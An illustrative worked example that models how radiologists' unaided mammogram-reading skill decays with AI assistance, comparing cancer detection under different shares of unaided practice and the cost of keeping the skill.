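Suppose a breast-screening department must decide for itself how much unaided practice its radiologists need. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The department reads 20,000 mammograms a year, and 200 of them show a cancer. Skill, S, follows the earlier model of practice and forgetting, with the same speeds, but reading a mammogram with AI now counts as a fifth of the practice of reading one without it. If the radiologists read a share w without AI, their practice u and their eventual skill are:

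u = w + 0.2·(1 − w)

S = u/(u + 0.25)

At skill level S, they find a fraction 0.5 + 0.4·S of cancers without AI and 0.8 + 0.1·S with it. They start at S = 0.80 because they have worked unaided for years.

| Mammograms read without AI | Cancers found at first, per year | Cancers found once skill settles, per year | Cancers found per year if the AI then became unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 169 | 136 |
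| 10% | 175 | 168 | 142 |
| 20% | 174 | 167 | 147 |
| 50% | 170 | 165 | 156 |
| All | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| All, then checked again with AI | 176 | 176 | 164 |

A department that reads a fifth of its mammograms without AI would miss about two more cancers a year, both at first and later. But if the AI were unavailable for a whole year, the department would find 11 or 12 more cancers than it would have without this practice. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than seven weeks a year for the practice to increase the total number of cancers found, so it isn't worthwhile just to prepare for short breakdowns. It looks more useful if the department fears a faulty update that nobody notices, because staff can compare the AI's results with the unaided readings.

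Reading every mammogram alone and then checking it with AI does best in the table. If the second look took 30 seconds, it would add about 167 hours a year. The result assumes that radiologists try just as hard on the first reading when they know the AI will follow, and that they use its advice as well as if they had seen it from the start. If reading alone first lowered detection by three percentage points, radiologists would still keep their skill, but they would find 170 cancers a year, hardly more than the 169 they would eventually find by always using AI from the start.

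The department could also use AI for every patient and have its radiologists practise on old mammograms whose outcomes it already knows. Reading 4,000 of these a year at a minute each would take 67 hours. British breast-screening radiologists already read regular test sets of difficult past cases. If their scores began to fall after AI was introduced, their hospitals would have a warning before an AI breakdown left patients relying on the radiologists alone.
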